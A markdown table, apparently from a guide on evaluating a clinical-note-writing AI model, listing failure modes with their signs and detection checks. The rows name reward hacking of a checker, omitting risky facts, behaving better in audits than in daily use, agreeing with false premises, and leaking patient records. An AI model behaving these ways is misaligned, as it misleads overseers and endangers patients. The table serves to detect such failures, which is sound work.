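| Failure | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Raters prefer notes that need little editing | Readiness scores rise but accuracy scores don't | Plant errors in well-written drafts and see whether raters still choose them |
| The model exploits a checker | Scores rise while answers get longer or oddly precise | Have experts label output from a model trained against the checker, and use a judge without the rubric |
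| The model leaves out risky facts | Notes get shorter and contain few false statements | Count allergies, doses and other essential facts |
| The model follows its grader | Notes are better in audits than in daily use | Fine-tune two copies on opposite information about the grader |
| The model agrees with false premises | It gives fluent answers to impossible requests | Mix false requests with similar valid ones |
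| Variety shrinks | Different wording describes the same few patients | Compare the frequency of diagnoses and outcomes with real notes |
| Preference data leak | Output contains names or copied passages | Plant canaries, test for memorized records and calculate ε per patient |
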